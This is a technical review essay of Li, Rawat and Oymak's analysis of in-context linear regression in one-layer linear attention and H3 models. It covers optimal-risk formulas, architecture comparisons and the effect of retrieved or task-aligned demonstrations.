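# Samet Oymak's fine-grained analysis of in-context linear estimation

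## Learning a linear rule from a prompt, and the exact error of one gradient step

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, Letey (2025) gives the example of a language model that receives a few English words with their Klingon translations and must then translate "Earth". Theorists often study a simpler version, in which each example is a list of numbers with a numerical label and one hidden linear rule produces every label in the prompt. In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) calculated the lowest error that one-layer sequence models can reach on this version.

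They presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Yingcong Li was a doctoral student of Samet Oymak's at the University of Michigan, and Ankit Singh Rawat worked at Google Research in New York. In August 2025, Oymak became an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Michigan and a visiting faculty researcher at Google.

Earlier work had found that a simplified attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, solves the linear problem by something close to gradient descent. Li and colleagues asked whether other sequence models do the same, and why language models often need only a few examples when classical estimation of a rule with d unknown coefficients needs on the order of d. They also asked what happens when the attention weights have low rank and, separately, when a trained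 model is adapted to new tasks by adding a low-rank matrix to its frozen weights.

### The prompt and the one-step prediction

A prompt contains n demonstrations, each a feature vector x_i of d numbers with its label y_i, followed by a query x whose label is missing. The labels follow

y_i = x_iᵀβ + ξ_i,

where β is the task vector and ξ_i is random noise with variance σ². The task vector stays the same within a prompt and changes from one prompt to the next. The model has to predict the query's label, xᵀβ + ξ.

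Stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the n labels in a vector y. To fit a candidate rule b by least squares, one would minimise ‖y − Xb‖². The gradient of this at b = 0 is −2Xᵀy, so one gradient step from zero with step size ½ lands on b = Xᵀy, which is just the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its label. Preconditioning means multiplying the step by a d × d matrix W. The estimate of β becomes WXᵀy, and the prediction for the query is

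xᵀWXᵀy.

Training adjusts W over many prompts, after which W is frozen. The model learns about the current task only through Xᵀy, which it computes from each new prompt. On average Xᵀy equals nΣ_xβ, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features, so a good W has to undo both the factor n and the stretching by Σ_x.

Earlier papers had already linked this step to attention. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) constructed weights with which linear attention, the attention layer without its softmax step, carries out gradient steps on the demonstrations, and they noticed that trained networks were similar. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, then proved that the best possible single layer of linear attention performs exactly one preconditioned step, for noiseless labels and task vectors with no preferred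 direction. Mahankali and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion, and also covered task vectors with preferred directions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to this optimum even though the training problem is not convex. They also found the trained model brittle when the distribution of the features changes between training and use, as expected, since W undoes one particular Σ_x.

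All these results assume that the features and the task vector are independent. Li and colleagues relax that assumption and prove that linear attention and H3, a state-space model, both match the best single preconditioned gradient step under fairly broad conditions. Studying either model therefore reduces to finding the best W.

### Deriving the lowest risk

Theorem 1 of the paper treats the independent case. Features and task vectors are Gaussian, with full-rank covariance matrices Σ_x and Σ_β respectively. The objective is to minimise the population risk, which is the expected squared prediction error over prompts from this distribution.

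The derivation starts by whitening the features, that is, rescaling them so that every direction has variance one. Set x̄ = Σ_x^(−1/2)x and treat the rows of X in the same way to get X̄. To leave the labels unchanged, the task vector must absorb the opposite factor, β̄ = Σ_x^(1/2)β. Its covariance is then

Σ = Σ_x^(1/2) Σ_β Σ_x^(1/2),

the fused covariance, which combines the spread of the features with the spread of the tasks. Writing W̄ = Σ_x^(1/2)WΣ_x^(1/2), the prediction error is x̄ᵀ(β̄ − W̄X̄ᵀy) + ξ. Since x̄ has unit variance in every direction and is independent of the rest, averaging the square over queries leaves

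risk = E‖β̄ − W̄X̄ᵀy‖² + σ².

Expanding the square gives three pieces. The first, E‖β̄‖², is tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. The cross term is −2n tr(ΣW̄), because X̄ᵀy averages to nβ̄. The last piece needs the second moment of X̄ᵀy, and here it helps to look at a single demonstration. It contributes the vector x̄_i y_i, whose mean is β̄ and whose covariance, for a fixed task, is β̄β̄ᵀ + (‖β̄‖² + σ²)I. Averaged over tasks this covariance becomes Σ + MI, with

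M = tr(Σ) + σ².

The n demonstrations add up their covariances to nΣ + nMI, and the squared mean adds n²Σ. The total is n(n+1)Σ + nMI. (Li and colleagues get the same matrix by computing it entry by entry.) Putting the pieces together gives equation 34 of their appendix:

L(W̄) = M − 2n tr(ΣW̄) + n(n+1) tr(ΣW̄ᵀW̄) + nM tr(W̄W̄ᵀ).

This is a convex quadratic in W̄, so it has its minimum where the gradient vanishes. The condition is (n+1)ΣW̄ + MW̄ = Σ, which gives

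W̄ = ((n+1)I + MΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ and W = Σ_x^(−1/2) W̄ Σ_x^(−1/2).

Substituting this back, the lowest risk is M − n tr(ΣW̄).

M is the variance of a label, so it equals the error of a model that ignores the demonstrations and always predicts zero. The demonstrations reduce this error by n tr(ΣW̄). Along a direction in which Σ has eigenvalue λ, the estimate recovers on average a fraction nλ / ((n+1)λ + M) of the true component of β̄. This fraction is always below one but approaches one as n grows. It does so sooner in directions with large λ, which account for most of the variation in the labels.

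M contains tr(Σ) as well as σ², so even with noiseless labels, the optimal step shrinks its estimate as if the labels were noisy. Each label mixes contributions from all d directions, and a single step cannot separate them, so when estimating one direction, the signal in the others behaves like noise.

When the tasks are isotropic and the labels have no noise, the optimal W matches, up to rescaling, the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues had already found. Theorem 1 on its own is therefore a modest extension of earlier results, useful mostly because it gives the minimum risk in closed form for any pair of covariances and any noise level.

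### What the formula gives in numbers

Take the simplest case, Σ_x = Σ_β = I and σ = 0. Then M = d, the best W is the identity matrix divided by n + d + 1, and the risk is d − nd/(n+d+1). Divided by d, this normalised risk is

(d + 1) / (n + d + 1).

The normalised risk is one with an empty prompt and falls to one half at n = d + 1. It then falls slowly, and with d = 20, reaching 0.1 requires 189 demonstrations.

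Ordinary least squares does far better on the same data. With noiseless labels, d demonstrations in general position determine β exactly, so the error is zero once n ≥ d. When n < d, the minimum-norm rule that fits the demonstrations recovers the part of β in their span, which leaves a normalised risk of 1 − n/d. For d = 20, the two methods compare as follows.

| Demonstrations n | One preconditioned step | Least squares |
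|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0 |

"Optimal" in Theorem 1 means optimal among single gradient steps with a fixed W, not the best estimate the prompt allows. Least squares inverts the prompt's own XᵀX, whereas W can only correct for what XᵀX looks like on average. This difference remains when the labels are noisy. The best estimator for Gaussian tasks without a preferred direction is then ridge regression, which adds σ² times the identity to XᵀX before inverting it, so it also depends on the particular demonstrations.

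Label noise makes the one-step prediction moderately worse. At d = 20, n = 40 and σ² = 6, the normalised risk is 0.70. Noise in the query's own label, which no method could predict, accounts for 0.30 of this. The remaining 0.40 would be 0.34 with clean labels.

Structure in the tasks matters more. Suppose Σ_β = γ11ᵀ + (1−γ)I, where 1 is the vector of ones, so that the coefficients of β tend to rise and fall together. For γ = 0.9 and d = 20, one eigenvalue of Σ is 18.1 and the other nineteen are 0.1. Twenty demonstrations then reduce the normalised risk to 0.17, whereas reaching that level takes a hundred demonstrations when the tasks have no preferred direction. Fewer are needed because nearly all the uncertainty about β lies along one direction, and a single gradient step estimates β well in that direction.

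### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested their formulas on synthetic data, using much the same design throughout. The dimension was d = 20, and every training prompt had a newly drawn task vector. They trained each model for 10,000 iterations on batches of 128 prompts, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻³. For most experiments, they trained a separate model for each prompt length. They repeated every training from 20 random initialisations, kept the lowest test risk, and divided it by d.

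The experiments for Theorem 1 covered the noiseless isotropic case, noise levels σ² from 0 to 0.3d, and the correlated tasks above with γ at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. In all three settings, the measured curves for linear attention and H3 lie on the theoretical curves.

Keeping the best of 20 runs is reasonable because they were asking about the minimum of the training problem, and the match shows that real training can reach the predicted minimum. But they plot neither the average nor the spread, so we learn little about an ordinary run. A model that reached the optimum once in 20 attempts would produce the same figure as one that reached it every time. This difference may matter, since for the correlated tasks they trained more than 20 models per setting, "to ensure the optimal model is obtained". The convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett is some reassurance for linear attention, but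 it applies to idealised gradient flow rather than Adam, and does not cover H3.

### Unlimited training prompts, and what happens without them

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has a narrow scope. They minimise the population risk, which amounts to assuming unlimited training prompts. Their models start from random weights and train only on linear prompts, so they have no prior knowledge from pretraining. The analysis therefore does not cover tasks such as question answering, where a language model combines the examples in its prompt with knowledge from pretraining. Li and colleagues also leave to future work the possibility that certain contexts elicit undesirable behaviour that a model acquired in pretraining.

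Unlimited prompts is the assumption that other researchers have since done most to remove. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) studies nearly the same one-layer model trained on a fixed collection of N prompts, whose task vectors come from a list of only k. As the dimension d grows, the number of demonstrations and the number of distinct tasks have to scale with d, and the number of training prompts with d², roughly the number of entries in W.

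When k is smaller than d, the model does better on its k training tasks than on new ones, which is a sign of memorisation. With long prompts and plentiful training data, this gap shrinks linearly as k rises and disappears at k = d. By contrast, an estimator that assumes the current task is one of the k training tasks would need k to be exponentially large in d to do comparably well on new tasks.

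As the number of training prompts N approaches d², the test error rises. Without regularisation it becomes infinite at N = d² and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Longer prompts can also increase the error, whereas in Theorem 1 every additional demonstration lowers the risk. Lu and colleagues found a similar peak in transformers with softmax attention, at a value of N that grew roughly as d². Some of their derivations rely on heuristics that they describe as non-rigorous, though simulations agree with the results. They doubt that double descent would appear when every training step uses fresh prompts, as is nearly the case for large language models.

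The experiments on Theorem 1 use ten thousand batches of 128 prompts, or 1.28 million prompts, each with its own task vector. That is 3,200 times d² for d = 20. The experiments are therefore a fair test of the formula, but they don't test what happens when data is scarce.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied training with few prompts by exactly solving the training dynamics of a one-layer linear attention model at finite sizes. With d = 10, 100 demonstrations per prompt and 10 training prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose during training. With 100 training prompts, the error on new tasks fell steadily.

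## Why linear attention and the H3 state-space model reach the same error

Theorem 1 applies to linear attention and H3 because, on prompts of this kind, both layers can carry out a single step of preconditioned gradient descent (PGD) exactly and neither can do better. Neither layer was designed to perform PGD. Li and colleagues prove the result in their Proposition 1, mostly by multiplying out what each layer computes. The same algebra shows when the two models' errors differ.

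### The two layers

Each demonstration enters the model as a token z_i, which joins x_i and y_i into a list of d + 1 numbers. The query's token z consists of x and a zero in place of the missing label. Both layers have three learned matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, and a learned vector h that turns the output into a single number.

Linear attention compares the query with every demonstration. Its prediction is

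Σ_i (zᵀW_qW_kᵀz_i)(z_iᵀW_v h).

The first bracket is a similarity score between the query's token and demonstration i, and the second is a number computed from that demonstration alone. Linear attention omits the softmax step, which would make the scores positive and sum to one.

The state-space model (SSM) H3, which Fu and colleagues designed for language modelling, reads the prompt in order and carries the past in a running state. The layer works in d + 1 parallel channels. In each one, it multiplies a key (an entry of W_kᵀz_i) by a value (the same entry of W_vᵀz_i), then adds up these products over all positions, with weights from a convolution filter f. Finally it multiplies, or "gates", the sum with the matching entry for the query. The prediction is

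Σ_i f_{n+1−i} hᵀ[(W_qᵀz) ⊙ (W_kᵀz_i) ⊙ (W_vᵀz_i)],

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The weight f_{n+1−i} depends only on how far demonstration i stands from the query.

This is a simplified H3. In the original, the running state determines the filter. For example, a one-number state that shrinks by a factor ρ at every position gives f_k = ρᵏ, and ρ = 1 gives all demonstrations the same weight. Li and colleagues let f be any list of n + 1 numbers, which covers every filter a running state could produce. They also drop the shift operator, which H3 uses to combine a token's value with an earlier token's key. When neighbouring demonstrations are unrelated, these products average to zero and do not help the prediction. All their experiments use the original H3, and the results closely match Theorem 1, which suggests that neither simplification matters for this problem.

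### The proof

Start with attention. Let A be the block of W_qW_kᵀ that pairs the query's features with a demonstration's features, and a the column that pairs them with its label. Similarly, W_v h consists of a vector b, which multiplies the features, and a number c, which multiplies the label. The prediction is then

xᵀ(AXᵀ + ayᵀ)(Xb + cy) = xᵀW̃Xᵀy + xᵀAXᵀXb + c‖y‖²xᵀa,

with W̃ = cA + abᵀ. The first term is a PGD prediction, and the other two are left over.

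To see that the leftovers cannot help, reverse the sign of the task vector and of every feature vector, including the query. The labels stay the same, because each is a product of a feature vector and the task vector, plus noise. The PGD term also stays the same, since it contains two feature vectors besides the labels. The leftover terms contain three feature vectors or one, so they change sign. If a prompt and its reversed version are equally likely, the leftovers are therefore uncorrelated with the error of the PGD term, and the risk is

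risk of PGD with matrix W̃ + E[(leftovers)²].

Linear attention thus never beats the best PGD step, but it can match that step by setting A = W, c = 1, and a and b to zero.

Li and colleagues require that any product of an odd number of entries from the features and the task vector average to zero, and that the noise be independent of both and have odd moments of zero. Gaussian data with mean zero meets this condition, and so do their models of retrieval and task-feature alignment. If the tasks are independent of the features, it is enough for the task distribution to be symmetric around zero. They also show that, for all three kinds of data, the best attention layer matches PGD in its individual predictions as well as its average error.

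The argument for H3 is similar. Each channel multiplies one factor from the query by two from a demonstration. Products of a feature and a label add up to a PGD-like term, while products of two features or two labels are leftovers that change sign as before. However, the filter now multiplies each demonstration's contribution, which gives

xᵀWXᵀ(ω ⊙ y), with ω_i = f_{n+1−i}.

This is sample-weighted PGD, the same gradient step with a separate learned weight on each demonstration. H3 can implement it for any W and weights ω if the keys contain Wx_i and every value contains a copy of the label y_i. H3's lowest risk is therefore the same as that of sample-weighted PGD, which is no higher than PGD's.

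Linear attention and H3 reach the same minimum risk if the demonstrations follow the same distribution and are conditionally independent given the query and the task. For a fixed W, the risk is a convex quadratic function of the weights H3 gives the demonstrations, and swapping two weights doesn't change it. Replacing all the weights with their average therefore cannot raise the risk. So equal weights are optimal, W can absorb their common size, and both models reduce to PGD.

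Unequal weights waste part of the prompt. For isotropic features and tasks without noise, repeating the calculation behind Theorem 1 gives a normalised risk of

(d + 1) / (m + d + 1), where m = (Σω_i)² / Σω_i².

This is the earlier formula with n replaced by m, an effective number of demonstrations that equals n only when the weights are all the same.

### Tasks with a non-zero mean

The condition on odd moments fails if the tasks scatter around some vector μ other than zero, because tasks near μ are then more common than tasks near −μ. A good predictor would start its gradient descent at μ instead of at zero, and would predict

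xᵀμ + xᵀWXᵀ(y − Xμ).

Attention can produce the second term using a leftover term, by setting b = −μ. It cannot produce the first term, xᵀμ, because every part of its output contains two factors from the demonstrations and xᵀμ contains none.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) that linear attention alone has an irreducible error. Adding a linear version of the multi-layer perceptron, the transformer's other main component, brings the error close to the best possible.

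Even on a linear problem, the equivalence between linear attention and H3 depends on centred data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every prompt has the same task μ, with isotropic features and noiseless labels, so that a model could memorise μ and make no errors. At best, linear attention can multiply xᵀμ by a quantity such as ‖y‖², which varies from prompt to prompt. This leaves an error of 2/(n+2) relative to the variance of the labels, or 9% with 20 demonstrations. H3 can do better because each channel has its own key and value weights, which let it multiply xᵀμ by the sum of all ‖x_i‖². This sum varies much less, and at d = 20 the error falls to 0.5%. Li and colleagues mention that they assume centred data because their models have no bias terms.

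### Prompts on which unequal weights help

H3 did better than linear attention in two further experiments by Li and colleagues. In the first, they trained one model on all prompt lengths up to a maximum of 30, 50 or 80, instead of a separate model for each length. H3 had a lower average error and performed more consistently at longer lengths.

Sample weighting can give H3 an advantage over linear attention when prompts vary in length. For isotropic data, the best preconditioning matrix W is the identity divided by n + d + 1, where n is the number of demonstrations and d is the feature dimension, so it depends on the length of the prompt. A single attention layer has to use the same W for every length, which makes its steps too small for short prompts and too large for long ones. H3 can give less weight to positions far from the query. Only long prompts have demonstrations that far back, so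 the total weight grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

The gain from filtering should be fairly small. With d = 20 and a maximum length of 80, the lowest possible average risk is 0.458 with equal weights and 0.436 with the best filter, which weights the nearest demonstration about 4.5 times as heavily as one 80 places back. Using a separate model for each length would lower the average risk to 0.407.

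The second experiment used a task vector that drifts along the prompt. The label of demonstration i came from (i/n)β₁ + (1 − i/n)β₂, with β₁ and β₂ drawn independently, so later demonstrations are more informative about the query. The weights matter more here. If the query's task is β₁, the lowest normalised risk at d = 20 and n = 40 is 0.69 with equal weights and 0.55 with the best weights. With equal weights, the model estimates the midpoint of β₁ and β₂, so its risk stays above 0.5 however long the prompt is.

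Proposition 1 includes these cases, in that H3 always matches the best sample-weighted PGD, but Li and colleagues did not work out the optimal weights. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, another paper from Oymak's group, did. They describe the earlier theory of H3 as restricted to "the trivial setting of equal weights", and let every demonstration have its own task vector. Let r be the vector of correlations between these tasks and the query's task, and R the matrix of their correlations with each other. For isotropic features, the best weights are

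ω = (R + (d + σ² + 1)I)⁻¹r.

A demonstration gets more weight if its task resembles the query's, and less if it repeats what other demonstrations already provide. Finding W and ω together is a nonconvex problem, but Oymak and his coauthors prove that the solution is unique up to rescaling if the eigenvalues of R and of the feature covariance are not too spread out.

Gated linear attention models, which include recent recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV, multiply their running state at every token by a gate computed from that token. The weight of a demonstration is then the product of all later gates, so this weight, unlike H3's filter, can depend on the content of the prompt.

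When the first 20 demonstrations in a prompt come from an unrelated task and the last 20 come from the query's task, linear attention has a normalised risk of 0.76, with d = 20 and no noise. Gating can discard the first half and lower the risk to 0.51, the same as if the prompt contained only the relevant demonstrations.

A scalar gate doesn't help if the relevant half comes first. Its values lie between zero and one, so an older demonstration can never count for more than a newer one, and the best available choice is again equal weights. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues show that a vector of gates, one for each coordinate, removes this limitation. Both results need special tokens that mark where one task ends and the next begins, and trained models did worse without them. The analysis also fixes part of the structure of the attention matrices in advance, whereas Proposition 1 allows any weights.

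### Other state-space models and harder tasks

Li and colleagues concluded that the functions learned by different architectures "exhibit a strong degree of universality", but left open whether the result extends to SSMs other than H3.

In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer Mamba, trained by gradient descent from random weights, converges to a predictor that sums the vectors y_i x_i with exponentially decaying weights. After each demonstration, the state is multiplied by 2^(−1/n) and takes in the new vector, so the first demonstration ends up with about half the weight of the last. They interpret this as online gradient descent, which updates an estimate one example at a time, and contrast it with the nearly equal weights of a transformer.

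These weights make 100 demonstrations worth about 96, which raises the normalised risk only from 0.174 to 0.179 when d = 20. Jiang and colleagues also fixed the parameters that control the rate of decay instead of training them. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence that Mamba uses a different mechanism. It is more valuable as a proof that training an SSM on this problem succeeds, which Proposition 1 does not address.

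Oymak and his coauthors also point out that S4, a predecessor of Mamba, cannot learn the task. S4 outputs a fixed linear combination of its inputs, so it cannot multiply x_i by y_i. Linear attention, H3 and Mamba can all form the product of the query, a demonstration's features and its label. A one-step estimate needs little else, which is probably why their errors are so similar.

Oymak has since emphasized the differences more. In a talk for the University of Michigan's *Statistics Department Seminar Series*, he argued that the power of architectural building blocks "can be gauged from their capability to handle in-context regression tasks" of varying sophistication. The announcement is undated but calls him an associate professor, so the talk probably took place after his promotion in August 2025. Yingcong Li, by then at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave a talk with the same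 title at its *Statistics Seminar* in September 2025.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) make such a comparison in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*. They start from the same linear problem but require a prediction after every demonstration. They measure cumulative regret, the total squared error over T steps beyond that of the best possible predictor. As in the experiment with many prompt lengths, a model now has to do well on short and long prompts with the same weights.

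One-layer linear attention and one-layer SSMs with fixed decay can weight a demonstration only by its distance from the query. Arda and colleagues prove that any model with this restriction has regret of at least about ζ√T. In the notation of Theorem 1, ζ is the sum of √(λ_i(λ_i + M)) over the eigenvalues λ_i of the fused covariance Σ. The SSM attains this bound with exponentially decaying weights. Linear attention must weight all demonstrations within some window equally, and even with the best window its regret is larger by a constant factor.

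For isotropic tasks this factor is 2/√3, or about 15% more regret. It grows when a few directions dominate, because the SSM can use a different decay rate for each direction while attention has only one window. With negligible noise, attention has about twice the SSM's regret on the strongly correlated tasks of the previous section (γ = 0.9, d = 20).

Normalisation or additional layers let both kinds of model escape the bound, but some of the difference remains in practical models. Arda and colleagues trained a single-layer LLaMA-type transformer and a single-layer Mamba-2 on two filtering tasks. The optimal weights were equal in the first task and decayed exponentially in the second. The transformer learned flatter weights than Mamba-2 on both. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret on the first task, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret on the second. Starting each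 model from weights that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps, so the difference lies mostly in what the models learn easily rather than what they can represent.

Linear attention and SSMs differ more when the prompt doesn't present each label together with its features. If every label arrives K steps late, one-layer linear attention fails at any width, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of labels. A one-layer SSM succeeds if it has a convolution that reaches back K steps, which is a more general form of the shift operator that Li and colleagues removed from H3. Two layers of attention also succeed, but they need more memory than the SSM when the delay is short. In a related test on practical models, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2.

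Attention has the advantage when a model must look up content. In this version of the problem, each feature vector comes with one of R keys, and to predict a label the model must find the features that last appeared with a given key. Linear attention fails at any fixed depth, regardless of width. Softmax attention needs only two layers and a width proportional to log R. The selective SSMs that Arda and colleagues analyse need a state size roughly proportional to R, because they have to store every candidate separately, so the difference in width is exponential. In their experiments, as R rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed to perform well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

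## How retrieved and task-aligned examples change the error

Theorem 1 assumes that the demonstrations are unrelated to the query. People who build prompts for language models often choose demonstrations more carefully. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a search system fills the prompt with material similar to the query. Li and colleagues model this kind of correlation and a second, in which the features resemble the task vector. Proposition 1 covers both models, so Li and colleagues again need only find the best W for a single PGD step and its risk.

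### Demonstrations that resemble the query

A retriever might keep only examples whose cosine similarity to the query exceeds a threshold α. Li and colleagues replace this rule with a Gaussian model that is easier to analyse. The query x and the task vector β are independent standard normal vectors, and each demonstration has the features

x_i = αx + √(1−α²) g_i,

where g_i is fresh standard normal noise. The scaling leaves the overall distribution of x_i unchanged, so α controls only how closely the demonstrations resemble the query. At α = 0 they are independent of it, and at α = 1 they are copies of it.

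With W set to the identity, demonstration i contributes xᵀx_i x_iᵀβ to the prediction, apart from label noise. For a fixed query, this averages to

(α²‖x‖² + 1 − α²) xᵀβ ≈ (α²d + 1) xᵀβ,

because ‖x‖² is close to d. The amplification factor κ = α²d + 1 is therefore the factor by which correlation strengthens the signal in each demonstration. The noise grows as well. The weight xᵀx_i also multiplies the part of the label that is irrelevant to the query, and the mean square of this weight rises from d to about κd. The signal's power grows by κ² and the noise's by κ, which leaves a net gain of κ.

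Theorem 2 gives the result for large d, with α of order 1/√d and n of order d:

W ≈ I / (κn + d + σ²), risk ≈ d + σ² − κnd / (κn + d + σ²).

This is the large-d form of the risk for independent data with n replaced by κn, so n retrieved demonstrations give the same risk as κn independent ones.

Theorem 4 gives the exact answer for any α, n and d. Write s = α²(d+2) + 1 − α² and

D = α⁴n(d+2)(d+4) + α²(1−α²)(d+2)(d+2n+3) + (1−α²)²(d+n+1) + σ²s.

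Then W = (s/D)I and the risk is d + σ² − nds²/D.

For d = n = 20, no label noise and α = 0.2, κ is 1.8. The normalised risk falls from 0.51 for independent demonstrations to 0.36 by the approximation, or 0.37 by the exact formula. In higher dimensions, a weaker correlation can have the same effect. At d = 1,000, a correlation of 0.05 gives κ = 3.5, so halving the risk takes about 290 demonstrations instead of about 1,000.

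Some error remains even at α = 1, where every demonstration equals the query and, without noise, every label is the correct answer. A model that copied any label would make no error. The PGD step instead predicts cn‖x‖²xᵀβ, where c is the learned step size, and this is correct only if cn‖x‖² equals one. Since ‖x‖² varies from query to query, with mean d and variance 2d, no fixed c works for all of them. The relative squared error is about 2/d, and the labels have variance d, so the unnormalised risk stays near 2 however many copies the prompt contains. Its exact value is 2d/(d+4), which gives a normalised risk of 0.083 for d = 20. At that dimension, a single step has lower risk with more than 231 independent demonstrations than with any number of copies of the query.

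### Demonstrations that resemble the task

The other model has a different motivation. If the task concerns countries, "France" is a plausible word and "Helium" is not, so knowing the task makes the inputs more predictable. Li and colleagues represent this by centring all features, including the query's, on a multiple of the task vector:

x_i = αβ + g_i, y_i = κ^(−1/2) x_iᵀβ + ξ_i.

The factor κ^(−1/2) keeps the typical size of the labels the same for every α. Under the same conditions as Theorem 2, Theorem 3 gives

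risk ≈ d + σ² − κnd / (κn + (d + σ²)/κ).

Li and colleagues summarise both models by saying that alignment multiplies the effective sample size by κ. For task-feature alignment, their own formula implies more. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by κ gives

risk ≈ d + σ² − κ²nd / (κ²n + d + σ²),

which has the form used for independent data, with n multiplied by κ². The signal again grows by a factor of κ, but the weights xᵀx_i keep a mean square of about d, so the noise does not grow with it.

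Theorem 5 is the exact version. Without label noise, the normalised risk is

(1/κ) [1 + α²(d+2) − nN²/D′],

where N = 1 + 2α²(d+2) + α⁴(d+2)(d+4) and

D′ = α⁶n(d+2)(d+4)(d+6) + α⁴(d+2)(d+4)(3n+4) + α²(d+2)(3n+d+5) + d + n + 1.

The paper prints a slightly different coefficient for α², (d+2)(3n+d+3) + d + 8, which appears to be a slip. For d = n = 1, direct calculation gives 27, while the printed expression gives 30. The effect is small at the sizes used in the experiments. For d = n = 20 and α = 0.2, the correction raises the normalised risk from 0.272 to 0.274.

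Part of the apparent gain comes from how the data model generates labels. Because the features lean towards β, the labels no longer average zero but αd/√κ. A predictor that ignored the prompt and always output this mean would have a normalised risk of (1 + 2α²)/κ, or roughly 1/κ. Linear attention and H3 cannot do this, because they have no bias term and their output is always proportional to the query's features. At d = 20 and α = 0.2, the constant predictor has a risk of 0.60, and a PGD step needs about five demonstrations to match it.

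The table gives normalised risks for d = n = 20 without noise, using the corrected coefficient for alignment.

| α | κ | Retrieval, approximate | Retrieval, exact | Alignment, approximate | Alignment, exact | Constant guess under alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
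| 0.6 | 8.2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The approximations work well for retrieval but fail for strong alignment. At α = 0.6, the formula in Theorem 3 is too low by a factor of more than six. This value of α is outside the formula's intended range, since 1/√d is only 0.22 when d = 20.

### The experiments on correlated data

Li and colleagues trained linear attention on both kinds of data with the same design as before, using noiseless labels, up to 50 demonstrations, and α values of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In both experiments, the measured risk falls as α rises and matches the theoretical curves.

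The theoretical curves come from the exact formulas in Theorems 4 and 5. The match is therefore good evidence that trained attention reaches the best PGD step on correlated data as well, but it does not test the simpler Theorems 2 and 3, or the claim that alignment multiplies the sample size by κ. The models also trained on prompts with the same α as the test prompts, which matters a great deal.

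### Whether this explains few-shot learning

Li and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for why language models often need only a few examples. They conclude that aligned data are "crucial for the success of ICL [in-context learning] in few-shot settings".

Theorem 2 by itself doesn't get that far. If α shrinks like 1/√d, κ stays constant, and the number of demonstrations needed still grows in proportion to d. Few-shot learning requires a correlation that stays fixed as d grows. The exact formula in Theorem 4 covers this case, and for large d and no noise the normalised risk approaches

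(1 − α²) / (nα² + 1 − α²).

About 1/α² demonstrations are enough to halve the risk, and this number does not depend on the dimension d. At d = 1,000 and α = 0.3, ten demonstrations reduce the risk to 0.50, whereas ten independent ones would leave it at 0.99.

A simpler method reaches the same limit without using the features. Each retrieved label equals αxᵀβ plus noise, so one can average the labels and multiply by a suitable constant. The risk of this estimate equals the expression above for every d. At d = n = 20 and α = 0.6, the risk is 0.08, lower than the 0.14 of the PGD step. In high dimensions, then, retrieval helps mainly because similar inputs have similar labels, much as in nearest-neighbour prediction, and the model need not learn much about the task vector as a whole.

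A retriever would also probably fail to find such close matches if features were isotropic. Two independent vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, and values near 0.3 are extraordinarily rare. Picking the ten closest examples from a database of a million gives κ of about 20 in any large dimension. At d = 1,000, this lowers the normalised risk only to about 0.83. Real text has far more structure than isotropic noise, so close matches are easier to find, but much of the reduction in risk would then come from that structure. Li and colleagues did not estimate α or d for any language model.

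Under task-feature alignment with a fixed α, the problem is nearly trivial in high dimensions because the constant guess has a risk of about 1/κ, which tends to zero.

Li and colleagues describe their retrieval analysis as "not precise and fully formal". Theorem 4 is exact for the Gaussian model, so the imprecision comes from using that model in place of a similarity threshold and from the approximation in Theorem 2, which they give without an error bound. They also note that a practical system must account for the quality of the collection it searches, because poor examples can harm the prediction.

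### Adding retrieved examples only after training

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) later studied that problem in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*. They train the same one-layer linear attention only on prompts with m independent demonstrations, then freeze the weights. At test time, they add n retrieved examples to the m ordinary ones. Each retrieved example has the features x + r_i, where r_i is a small random offset with variance δ² in each direction, and its label may be noisier than an ordinary example's.

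The frozen matrix is I/(m + d + 1), which they multiply by m/(m + n) to allow for the longer prompt. Their Proposition 1 splits the resulting error into a part due to label noise and a part that remains even with clean labels. The noise part falls like 1/n as retrieved examples accumulate. The other part is of order

‖β‖² [d/m + d²(n/(m+n))²],

which rises with n and levels off at order d²‖β‖² instead of going to zero. Retrieval therefore has an error floor, and adding examples eventually does harm. According to their Proposition 2, the best number of retrieved examples is small and does not grow with m, and the improvement it brings shrinks like 1/m².

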